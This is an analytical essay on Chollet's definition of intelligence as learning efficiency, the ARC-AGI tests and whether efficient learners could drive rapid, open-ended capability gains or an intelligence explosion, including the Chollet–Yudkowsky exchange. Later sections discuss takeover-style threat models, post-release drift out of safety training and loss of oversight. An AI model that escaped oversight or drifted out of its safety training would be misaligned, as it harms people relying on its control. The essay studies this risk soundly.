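# Rising learning efficiency in AI as a warning sign under efficiency-based theories of intelligence

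## Intelligence as learning efficiency, and why the idea has supported doubts about AI risk

Efficiency-based theories hold that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, the skills a system already has, however impressive, are at most indirect evidence of its intelligence. The idea is old. Alfred Binet, co-author of the first intelligence test, described a basic "faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". The best-known version in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. That paper has led to a series of AI tests.

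The theory matters to the debate about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. Many scenarios in that debate involve a system whose abilities grow fast and extend into areas its developers never trained it for. Today's leading systems learn from enormous quantities of data, and some people infer from an efficiency-based theory that such systems cannot grow in that way. If they are right, a rise in learning efficiency would deserve attention because it would remove this reason for reassurance. Whether a system that can learn almost anything quickly is dangerous also depends on the goals it pursues, the people who use it and the things it can access.

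### Skill and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from a disagreement between two founders of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy emphasized tasks that a machine has never seen and that nobody has prepared it for. Researchers mostly followed Minsky and compared machines with people at chess, Go and video games.

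Chollet objects that these contests measure the wrong thing. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that could also be used to learn many other things. A machine may have acquired the same skill in another way, in which case its play is not evidence of that general ability.

Chollet describes how developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors (what a system knows about a task before any experience of it) or unlimited training data, without improving the system's ability to handle anything new. IBM's engineers used the first method with Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by building in the knowledge beforehand. OpenAI's system Five relied on the second. It learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and defeated top human players. But it handled only 16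 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

His simplest example is a lookup table. The program stores situations from a game, each with a good response, and answers any new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. With enough data, it can master any video game. But its ability to generalize depends only on how it measures nearness, so adding a billion more entries would not improve that ability.

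Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalization. An image classifier that recognizes cats in new photographs shows local generalization. A robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalization. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks across an unknown range of domains, which in 2019 Chollet attributed only to living things. He also requires that the situations be new to the developer as well as to the system. Otherwise the developer can solve the problem in advance and build the solution into the system, and any intelligence it shows is the developer's.

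### The formula

To make this precise, Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. An intelligent system meets a task in a training phase, receives situations and feedback, and generates a "skill program", a frozen version of what it has learned to do. An evaluation phase then runs the skill program on new situations. Skill is a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of the system that generated it. For a system $IS$ and a chosen range of tasks, the intelligence score is

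$$I_{IS,\,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

For each task, the formula divides generalization difficulty by priors plus experience, sums the results over the possible training histories, weighted by their probabilities, and multiplies the sum by the value of the task. It then averages over all tasks.

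- $T$ is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks that matter for the comparison. Chollet holds that intelligence has no meaning apart from some scope.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill at which one counts the task as solved.
- $\omega_T$ is the value one places on solving it. The choice is subjective, and a measure of human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human life.
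- $C$ is a curriculum, Chollet's name for one possible training history. The sum includes only the histories that bring the system up to the threshold.
- $P_C$ is the probability of that history. Failed histories contribute nothing, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score.

The other three terms use algorithmic complexity, written $H$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. The conditional version, $H(a|b)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ given $b$ as input. If $b$ already contains most of $a$, $H(a|b)$ is small because the program only has to supply the rest.

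Priors, $P_{IS,T}$, are the fraction of the task's shortest solution that the system contains at the start. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so irrelevant facts add almost no penalty.

Experience, $E_{IS,T,C}$, is the sum of the relevant, new information the system receives at each training step, again relative to the length of the solution. Once a system has learned something, repeating it adds nothing to this sum. If one system needs ten steps of a course and another needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps for the first and all hundred for the second.

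Generalization difficulty, $GD_{IS,T,C}$, captures how far the test departs from the training. Take the shortest program that would have performed perfectly on the training situations, together with the system in its starting state, and ask how much of the solution to the evaluation one would still have to write. That remainder, as a fraction of the whole solution, is the difficulty. It is zero when the simplest lesson of the training carries over unchanged. (Chollet's wording at this point describes the fraction that the training solution explains, but his equation gives the fraction it leaves unexplained, and the rest of his discussion fits the equation.)

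Suppose two systems learn the same unfamiliar card game to the same standard. System A needs 10 units of priors and experience combined, and system B needs 1,000. If both always succeed, and the value term is 1 and the generalization difficulty 0.5 for each, the formula gives A a score of 0.5/10, or 0.05, and B a score of 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. A's score is 100 times B's, even though any test of performance at the game would rank them equal.

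The units are arbitrary, since the paper scales priors between 0 and 1 and only the ratio matters here. But assuming equal difficulty overstates B's score if much of B's thousand units is built-in knowledge, because difficulty also depends on the system's starting state. Relevant built-in knowledge therefore raises the denominator and tends to lower the numerator. A system that starts with the complete solution has nothing left to generalize, so its score on that task falls to about zero however well it performs.

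Nobody can calculate the score for a real system. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that algorithmic complexity is uncomputable and that no computable function even approximates it to within a fixed error. He also shows that generalization difficulty depends on the programming language used to measure program length. A task with a difficulty of 1/100 in one language can have a difficulty of almost 1 in another. Gurevich still likes the informal definition and treats the mathematics more as inspiration than as a foundation. That seems a fair reading, since Chollet offers the formalism as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. For the argument about risk, this means that the formula can define learning efficiency, but any claim about how much of it a given AI system has must rest on tests.

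The ARC-AGI tests (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) attempt to measure this quantity in practice. Chollet published the first with his 2019 paper, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. ARC-AGI-1 and its harder 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, try to hold priors and experience fixed by making each task a unique puzzle on colored grids, with only a handful of worked examples. The puzzles require only elementary notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small games that come without instructions, and counts a player's moves. In its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation expected this to allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency.

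### Other definitions built on adaptation

Other researchers share Chollet's emphasis on adaptation. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources: the system has finite capacity, works under time pressure and must accept tasks of any content. Wang counts the attempt to adapt regardless of its outcome, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past but fails because the world has changed is still intelligent. In Chollet's formula, by contrast, a training history that ends in failure adds nothing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, proposes the speed of adaptation to new tasks as the measure of progress. The paper describes people as remarkably able to learn a wide range of things quickly,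 among the tasks for which evolution prepared them. It considers human ability unimpressive outside that range, and describes even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as good at chess only by human standards. Goldfeder and colleagues also call Chollet's description of human intelligence as general "in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms.

### The skeptical inference

The argument below is a reconstruction of how these ideas lead to doubt about catastrophic risk. Writings from the ARC Prize Foundation support the first three steps, and the fourth applies the reasoning to risk.

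1. Open-ended gains in capability, into domains that developers neither chose nor trained for, require efficient learning.
2. Current AI systems do not learn efficiently.
3. Their gains therefore stay limited to what developers train them on.
4. Catastrophic scenarios assume open-ended gains, so they do not apply to current systems.

*ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's overview of the tests, supports the first premise with the example of humans. It holds that only people are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, and that an intelligence that could speed up innovation would need a general ability to acquire skills. This is plausible, but it generalizes from a single example.

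The second premise is an empirical claim about AI systems at a particular time. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, argued in April 2026 that even models that reason step by step before answering remain tied to task-specific training. On this account, they can automate work in a domain when the underlying model knows enough about the domain and the domain provides an exact check on whether an answer is correct. Human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way. The same paper grants these models a degree of "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle problems one has not learned a method for. The premise is therefore safer if it says that current systems learn much less efficiently than people, which is a difference of degree and can change.

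High scores do not settle whether AI models learn efficiently. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, observes that AI models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1. The foundation suspects that some of this skill came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results until hardly anything in the real test is new. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number-to-color code of the ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This suggests that the model was familiar with ARC data, but does not show how much of its score that familiarity explains.

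A model trained on a large part of the internet is not inefficient at a new game for that reason alone, because Chollet's denominator counts only information relevant to the task. One would have to show that the training data contained much of the solution. That data counts as priors if the system being measured is the finished model, but as experience if the system is the whole training procedure. "Skill acquisition" also has a narrow sense in the ARC tests. *PotARCin* takes it to mean inferring a rule within one task, and distinguishes it from continual learning, in which a system keeps what it learns and carries it from one task to the next. Open-ended growth would seem to require keeping and building on new skills, so a system could do well in the narrow sense and still fall short of what the first premise describes.

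The third line of argument follows from its premises but is weaker than it sounds, because training can cover a great deal. The foundation itself expects agents that can automate a broad range of tasks to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. It expects investment in data and automatic checking to determine which domains come first, and it includes some scientific research among those domains. Such gains are limited to what developers pay for, but that limit may be very high.

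The last step seems to us the least secure, because it assumes that catastrophe requires open-ended gains, and nothing in the definition supports that assumption. Harm depends on a system's skill, and under Chollet's distinction a system can have any level of skill with very little intelligence. If developers gave a system superhuman skill at breaking into computer networks without making it an efficient learner, it would rank low on his measure and could still do great damage. The skeptical inference therefore applies only to scenarios in which a system outgrows what its makers prepared it for. It does not address the misuse or failure of narrow but powerful systems.

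Wang bases his doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intelligence, on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is a set of problems one can solve, he writes, machines may well overtake people with no visible limit. But if it is a set of principles, whoever builds an intelligent machine has understood them, and the machine stays comprehensible even where it solves some problems better than people do. This argument does not depend on current machines learning inefficiently, so more efficient learning would not weaken it. However, a machine whose principles people understand could still be hard to predict in detail, since on Wang's own account its behavior depends on its experience, and it could still be harmful.

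According to the first premise, efficient learning is necessary for open-ended gains. If AI systems came to learn efficiently, the second premise would be false and the reassurance would lose its support. But the opposite conclusion would not follow without the further claim that efficient learning is enough, or nearly enough, to produce such gains.

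## The case that efficient learners would gain capabilities quickly and without a fixed limit

Efficient learning could be necessary for open-ended gains without being sufficient. Anyone who expects efficient learning to produce such gains has to show that it is enough by itself, or that the other requirements are already met.

People are the standard example of efficient learners, but their record is a reason for caution. One person masters only a few fields in a lifetime. Human brains have also changed little in 20,000 years, while most of the growth in what humanity can do came in the last few centuries. If efficient learning were enough by itself, that growth should have come much sooner. Defenders of the sufficiency claim can reply that machines escape some human limits, since they can run faster than brains and their owners can copy them. But these advantages come from running on computers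 and do not follow from an efficiency-based theory.

The theory supports part of the claim. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet described general intelligence as the ability to approach any skill and "very quickly master it using very little data". His formula captures "very little data" because experience is in the denominator. It captures "any skill" only partly, because the score is an average over a chosen range of tasks, so a system could score well while failing badly at some of them. It doesn't capture "very quickly" at all, because it counts experience as information and has no term for time or computing power. A system that calculates for a month after each example can therefore score as well as one that takes a second.

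The table separates three conclusions that people draw from efficient learning. Each is stronger than the one above it.

| Conclusion | What the definition contributes | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system learns any single new skill fast | It needs little experience | The experience exists and arrives quickly, and learning from it does not take too much computing |
| (b) Its capabilities spread into domains the developer did not choose | It can learn tasks that nobody prepared it for | It meets such tasks, can tell whether it is doing well, and keeps what it learns |
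| (c) It learns to improve learning, so progress accelerates | AI research is among the skills it could learn | Each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even as good ideas become harder to find |

### From little experience to little time

A hypothetical example, with invented figures that do not describe any existing system, shows how much fast learning depends on the extra premises. Suppose a skill takes a person 2,000 hours of practice, about one working year. A system that learns with equal efficiency but runs ten times faster needs 200 hours, or just over eight days without a break. If 100 copies each learn a different skill and then pool what they learn, they acquire in the same time 100 skills that would take one person 100 working years.

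That calculation assumes all of the practice can run faster, but often some of it can't. A trainee doctor, for example, has to wait to see whether a patient recovers. If half the experience must happen at real-world speed, the system spends 1,000 hours on that half and 100 hours on the rest. The total is 1,100 hours, or about 46 days, so the tenfold speed advantage shrinks to less than twofold.

In general, let $H$ be the hours a person needs, $s$ the system's speed relative to a person, $f$ the fraction of the experience that must happen at real-world speed, and $e$ the system's learning efficiency relative to a person's. The time it needs is

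$$T = \frac{H}{e}\left(f + \frac{1-f}{s}\right)$$

A higher speed shrinks only the second term in the brackets. If half the experience has to happen at real-world speed, a computer with human learning efficiency needs at least 1,000 hours to learn the skill, however fast it runs. Higher efficiency shrinks both terms, so a system that needs a quarter of the experience a person needs would finish in 275 hours at the same tenfold speed. When practice has to take place in the physical world, greater learning efficiency can therefore reduce the learning time below the minimum possible with faster chips alone.

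*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues against a rapid "takeoff" in AI capability because innovation through real-world experiment faces "irreducible temporal constraints" that intelligence alone cannot overcome. A good learner may need fewer experiments, but it cannot make a cell culture grow faster. The paper restricts its argument to scenarios that require new work in the physical world. The argument is much weaker for programming or mathematics, where a computer can do most of the practice and check the results.

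The formula also leaves out computing power. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that an AI able to learn on the job might in effect become a superintelligence quite rapidly, even with no further progress in algorithms. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that this might take longer if learning from few examples uses a great deal of computing. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected single training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, more than 3,000 times as many. A machine that matched the best human learners while using only as much computing as a brain would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt concluded that machines will either learn less efficiently than that or use more computing on each example. His conclusion seems to assume that such a sudden jump will not happen.

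In the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes takes that kind of jump seriously. "Foom" is the older name for a scenario where a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. Byrnes guesses that a machine with human-level ability could run on about one gaming graphics card, and could even do all its training there. He bases this mostly on estimates of how much computing the brain does. If he is right, the need for computing power would hardly slow an efficient learner down. But efficient learners could still spread slowly, limited by the supply of chips, if they need far more computing than the brain appears to use. Nobody has built such a learner, so neither view has been tested directly.

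### Learning many jobs at once

To argue that capabilities would spread, Byrnes points to the human brain. About eight billion copies of basically one design exist, and a person who wants to do industrial design can work out how. By contrast, he expects that researchers who wanted a language model to run a restaurant would propose training it on the files and emails of successful restaurant owners, or having it practice in a simulated restaurant. No human owner learned the trade that way, and for many jobs the data would be expensive or would not exist. An efficient learner would not need this development work, so its developer would no longer decide which skills it acquires.

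Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a similar picture. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described the system he hopes to build as "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that is eager but knows little and is sent out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error on the job. He also gave a reason to think that much better learning is possible. He said evolution may have prepared people for seeing and walking, but hardly for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. People still learn those well, which suggests that they have a better general method of learning and don't rely only on inherited knowledge. He thought nobody yet knew how to build such a system, and he expected it to take 5 to 20 years.

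Patel argued that if instances of one model work throughout the economy, learn on the job and merge what they learn, the result is one model that can do every job. People cannot merge their minds in this way. He suggested that such a model would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own software, and in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast he called the process a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Despite the name, the way the system learns can stay the same throughout while its stock of skills grows, so the scenario is a fast version of (b) and does not require (c).

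The scenario relies heavily on copies pooling what they learn. If the 100 copies in the illustration could not do this, there would be 100 specialists after 200 hours. Their owner could duplicate any of them, which would already matter a great deal to the economy, but no single system would have all 100 skills. One copy learning them one after another would need 20,000 hours, or more than two years without a break. If half the experience had to come at real-world speed, it would need 110,000 hours, or about twelve and a half years. Problems that require several skills together would need teams whose members explain things to each other, much as people do now.

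Explanations are a poor substitute for merged skills. In the essay, Patel asks the reader to imagine a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake, then writes instructions for the next student, who has to do better from the notes alone. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel was describing how people have to teach today's language models, but the comparison applies equally to copies that can exchange only text.

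Merging the models themselves is also difficult. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that continual learning usually requires changing a model's parameters, the internal numbers that store what it has learned. These changes often cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new task makes the model worse at old ones. The paper gives this as the reason current language models mostly stay fixed after training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a possible way around this problem, crediting the idea to the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialized agents would do their jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. Pooling would then be a training process with its own costs and delays. Companies that employ the agents might also refuse to share what the agents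 learn there.

Even perfect pooling has diminishing returns when copies learn similar things. In the same essay, Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. The 100 copies in the illustration avoid this problem only because each learns a different skill. Patel also expects continual learning to arrive in stages, with rival companies copying each advance, so he does not foresee runaway gains for whichever company gets there first. In the interview, Sutskever predicted that companies would specialize, because a rival would not want to repeat a large investment in learning one field. Patel replied that a company with the first such learner could assign an instance to every job. Sutskever called the argument valid but said his strong intuition was that things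 would not go that way. That leaves Patel's objection unanswered, although his own doubts about a runaway leader are consistent with Sutskever's intuition.

To extend its abilities to unfamiliar work, a system also needs feedback, and outside a test it often has to judge for itself whether an attempt went well. Sutskever gave the example of a teenager learning to drive, who senses at once how badly the lesson is going and adjusts without a teacher. Greenblatt, in his comment on Patel's essay, named reliable self-assessment and learning from few examples as two abilities in which AI systems lagged behind people in 2025. A system could become much better at learning from few examples and still fail to extend its abilities to unfamiliar work because it cannot recognize its own mistakes.

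Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the sharpest criticism of this whole line of thought. Reed argues that a system gets good at most things only through practice, and that for most tasks AI companies have nothing for it to practice on. The internet is full of code, which is what programmers actually produce, but it has mostly commentary and advice on negotiating or running a company. Reed compares learning from such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even a thousandfold gain in efficiency does not help if there is no relevant data. He also thinks simulation cannot fill the gap, because people reveal what they want in markets only by making actual choices.

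Reed's criticism is strong against the idea that a system confined to a data center could become superhuman at everything before anyone noticed. It is much weaker against Patel and Sutskever, whose learners gain their skills by working in the world. Reed also expects superintelligence to arrive eventually through such deployment. Learning efficiency matters most once deployment starts to produce a little relevant data, because it determines how much a system can learn from that data. Reed's argument therefore mainly concerns where the gains would appear. If they depend on deployment, outsiders would have some chance to watch them happen.

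### Improving the learner itself

In the interview with Sutskever, Patel also described how progress could accelerate if the learning algorithm became as good as Sutskever at AI research, or better, and used that skill to improve itself. Efficient learning would help directly, because much AI research consists of learning from experiments that take time and computing power. A researcher that learns more from each experiment makes more progress with the same equipment. But one such gain could speed up research without starting a chain reaction, which would require each improvement to make further improvements come faster.

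Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines when this happens. Many models of the process use the equation

$$\dot{A} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is a measure of an AI system's capability, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it grows, $k$ is a constant, and $r$ sets how strongly present capability speeds up further growth. Growth is exponential if $r$ is 1, slower than exponential if $r$ is between 0 and 1, and fast enough for $A$ to reach infinity in a finite time if $r$ is above 1.

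To see what determines $r$, Ord takes a standard economic model of research and lets AI supply all the labor. In this model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output because they duplicate each other's work, an effect represented by an exponent $\lambda$ of at most 1. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, an effect represented by $\beta$. If the amount of computing hardware stays fixed, $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, so growth is faster than exponential only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With a $\lambda$ of 0.7, for example, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives an $r$ of 1.2 and faster-than-exponential growth, while a $\beta$ of 0.9 gives an $r$ of 0.8 and slower-than-exponential growth. Sutskever has remarked that literal copies of him would bring diminishing returns because research benefits from people who think differently, which is a reason to expect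 a low $\lambda$.

In this version of the model, $A$ is the amount of research labor an AI supplies per unit of computing, which is different from learning efficiency. Ord calls the outcome an "efficiency explosion" and notes that there is still no actual model of an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also uses "efficiency" to mean output per unit of computing. In its model, self-sustaining acceleration from software alone requires AI to take over a growing share of research tasks and to use less computing on the tasks it already performs, and neither can replace the other. An efficient learner might help with the first by picking up research tasks quickly, but it could make the second harder if learning from few examples uses a great deal of computing.

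Ord's main contribution is to draw attention to the generation time, the length of one round of improvement. Suppose each round doubles capability. If every round takes six months, growth is exponential. If the first takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds take twelve months in total, and modelled capability reaches infinity by then. If no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a new learning method needs a trial before anyone knows whether it works, growth settles into one doubling a month, which is extremely fast but still exponential. The fraction of experience that must happen at real-world speed, which limits how quickly a system learns one skill, can therefore also limit how quickly one generation follows another.

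Reed also questions how isolated AI researchers could develop a better method of continual learning. He argues that to compare methods, they would need a wide variety of real problems, as evolution had. This objection seems weaker than his point about missing data. Sutskever's observation about mathematics and programming suggests that a learning method can work well on problems it wasn't developed on. If so, a moderate range of test problems might be enough to find a good method.

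AI progress might also accelerate first and produce efficient learning as a result. Patel reports in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that the leading companies plan to automate AI research with today's data-hungry methods and then have the automated researchers solve learning efficiency. In December 2025 he had called it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated people for decades, but by June 2026 he treated the question as open. Greenblatt thought it likely that AI would fully automate AI research before it matched the best human learners. In that case, a rise in learning efficiency would still signal fast progress to come, but it would appear only after much of the acceleration had begun.

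In these arguments, "without a fixed limit" means that the developer's choice of training tasks no longer determines what the system can come to do. Computing power, the available experience and the time that experiments take would still limit it, and none of the arguments requires unlimited growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, and he treats explosive growth as a possible description of one part of a curve that eventually flattens.

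### From fast learning to catastrophe

Even if all three conclusions hold, a catastrophe would also depend on the system's goals, its users, what it can access, and whether anyone can stop it in time.

Sutskever told Patel that "the whole problem is the power", but his explanation also concerned goals. He described a very powerful system that pursues even a sensible aim so single-mindedly that people might not like the results. He also suggested that systems may be hard to align with human values because they learn those values in a fragile way, and that this may be another case of unreliable generalization. If so, better learning could make systems' goals safer while also making them more capable. Sutskever considered the question unanswerable for now.

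*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* distinguishes a system's intelligence from its knowledge and the actions available to it, and proposes that governments focus on the last two. An efficient learner that encounters only card games will become very good at card games and little else. However, efficient learning makes it harder to keep dangerous knowledge from a system, because a small amount of relevant experience may be enough to acquire it. The danger would also vary by field. A system can practice breaking into computer networks entirely in software, whereas learning to produce a biological weapon would probably involve slow laboratory work with materials that others can control.

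Efficient learning most directly affects the premise about oversight. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that a model that keeps learning after release could drift into unsafe behavior, either because malicious users feed it corrupted data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. It suggests monitoring after release as a possible remedy. Acceleration would add another problem because, as Ord points out, larger jumps in capability between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A system that learned new jobs one at a time, in public view, would preserve more of those chances.

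## What proponents of the theory say about runaway progress and risk

In 2017, two years before his paper on measuring intelligence, Chollet published one of the best-known arguments against an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI systems. Since then he has founded a laboratory that is trying to build efficient learners, and he has moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier at least once. The table compares his views with those of Mike Knoop, his co-founder at the ARC Prize Foundation, and two other critics of today's language models, Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

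| | (a) Learns any single new skill fast | (b) Capabilities spread into domains nobody chose | (c) Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet in 2017 | Only in surroundings that suit the learner | Denies it, because all intelligence is specialized | Denies it |
| Chollet since 2019 | Accepts it as part of what general intelligence means | Accepts it as the aim of his laboratory | No retraction of the 2017 denial found |
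| Knoop | Accepts it through the foundation's definition of AGI | Not researched | Not researched |
| LeCun | Makes speed of adaptation the measure of progress | Favors specialized systems | Not researched |
| Marcus | Includes quick mastery of new video games in a bet about what AI can do | Doubts it of current systems, but expects a great deal from AGI | No statement found |

### Chollet's 2017 essay and its critics

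Chollet's essay circulated under a title that called an intelligence explosion impossible and, at the Lifeboat Foundation, as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet starts from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a better one and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Thorstad counts Good, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among the AI pioneers who have defended versions of this idea.

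Chollet argues against the idea of a "seed AI" that starts out slightly better than people at general problem-solving and soon surpasses them by orders of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term in 1998, answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He argued only that Chollet fails to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen. He also preferred to discuss "capability gain" in general, since a system can improve very fast without redesigning itself. Much of the exchange therefore applies to the spread of capabilities as well as to acceleration.

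**Intelligence is situational.** Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He argues that humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses, and he doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He concludes that improving the brain alone can't make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, because the body and the environment have to develop along with it.

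Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds in which the past reveals nothing about the future. The real world has patterns, and some methods can learn a wider range of them than others. He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession, by contrast, starts with no knowledge of the bias. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails it predicts

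$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a chance of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads 151/227, or about two thirds. For the coin that suits the fixed program, which lands heads 73% of the time, the rule gets close to the right figure after a couple of hundred flips, and it can do the same for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, because someone who sees heads, tails, tails repeating will predict each flip, while the rule only learns that a third of the flips are heads. Neither is general in an absolute sense, but each can predict well in more kinds of world than the fixed program. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* added that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in this universe, so it hardly matters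 that it would be helpless in a random one.

This reply seems right to us, and Chollet's later theory, from 2019, supports it. In that theory's terms, the fixed program has its solution built in, whereas Laplace's rule acquires the skill from experience. He still ties intelligence to a scope of tasks, but the scope can be very broad.

Yudkowsky also grants that any mind needs some experience to get from a general method to a specific problem, but he objects that "some" does not mean "a lot". He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus body. An efficiency-based theory measures how much experience a mind needs, so Chollet's argument is weakest against the kind of system he now wants to build.

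Chollet argues that the environment is what limits how much intelligence can achieve. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Today's surroundings are richer, but he says people with exceptionally high IQs still don't solve the major outstanding problems or gain unusual control over their lives. He expects an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, to do about as well as a smart person.

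Yudkowsky answers that all human brains are nearly the same. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so the careers of geniuses are little evidence of what a machine with such advantages could do. By Chollet's reasoning, one could have looked at the smartest chimpanzees and concluded that no human would ever reach the Moon. Yudkowsky's other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind. It taught itself Go in three days and far surpassed human players, whereas no person could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone.

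The chimpanzee comparison is strong, but AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky less than he suggests. It played millions of games against itself, so by Chollet's measure it learned inefficiently. It still learned quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and every game ends with a clear result, whereas medicine and business have no such simulator.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with part of the essay, accepting that the individuals who changed history typically needed more than intelligence. He mentioned the sad story of William James Sidis, a child prodigy. But he noted that even a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

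Chollet argues that most human problem-solving ability lies in books, computers, mathematics and the rest of a shared culture. In his view, no individual could build a superhuman AI. Civilization will build one over a long period, and that AI will be no more able to design its own successor than any one person is. He also argues that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), which examines the philosophical case for AI risk, draws a similar distinction between "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

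Yudkowsky tests the claim about brains by imagining AI researchers in a simulation that runs their minds 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI research might then go 50 times faster, while giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times faster would speed up their work at most fivefold. Nobody has measured either speedup, but Chollet's claim would require that the faster minds barely speed up research, which is hard to believe.

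He also objects that human civilization combines its brains badly. Every newborn has to learn from the beginning, while what one program has learned can be copied to another. People can exchange ideas only through slow channels such as speech. For example, Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum.

A machine can read whatever civilization has written down, so Chollet's argument is strongest for knowledge that nobody has recorded. Reed's objection that the internet contains little real practice in negotiating or running a company therefore supports Chollet's conclusion better than the claim that no mind works alone.

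Chollet argues that in practice, self-improving systems progress linearly or level off, because other parts of the system hold them back and opposing forces arise. He points out that such feedback loops are common. For example, manufacturing robots help build better robots, and empires use their conquests to make further conquests. His main example is science. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half century before. One reason he gives is that researchers need more training and work in narrower fields as knowledge grows.

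Yudkowsky thinks any graph of world economic output refutes the general claim, since output has grown exponentially. Some loops are also much faster than others, as a nuclear chain reaction shows. However, he broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently progressed in a roughly linear way, which he blames on human bureaucracies. Barak disagrees with both of them and thinks scientific progress has accelerated because scientists use its results, such as computer simulations, to make more progress.

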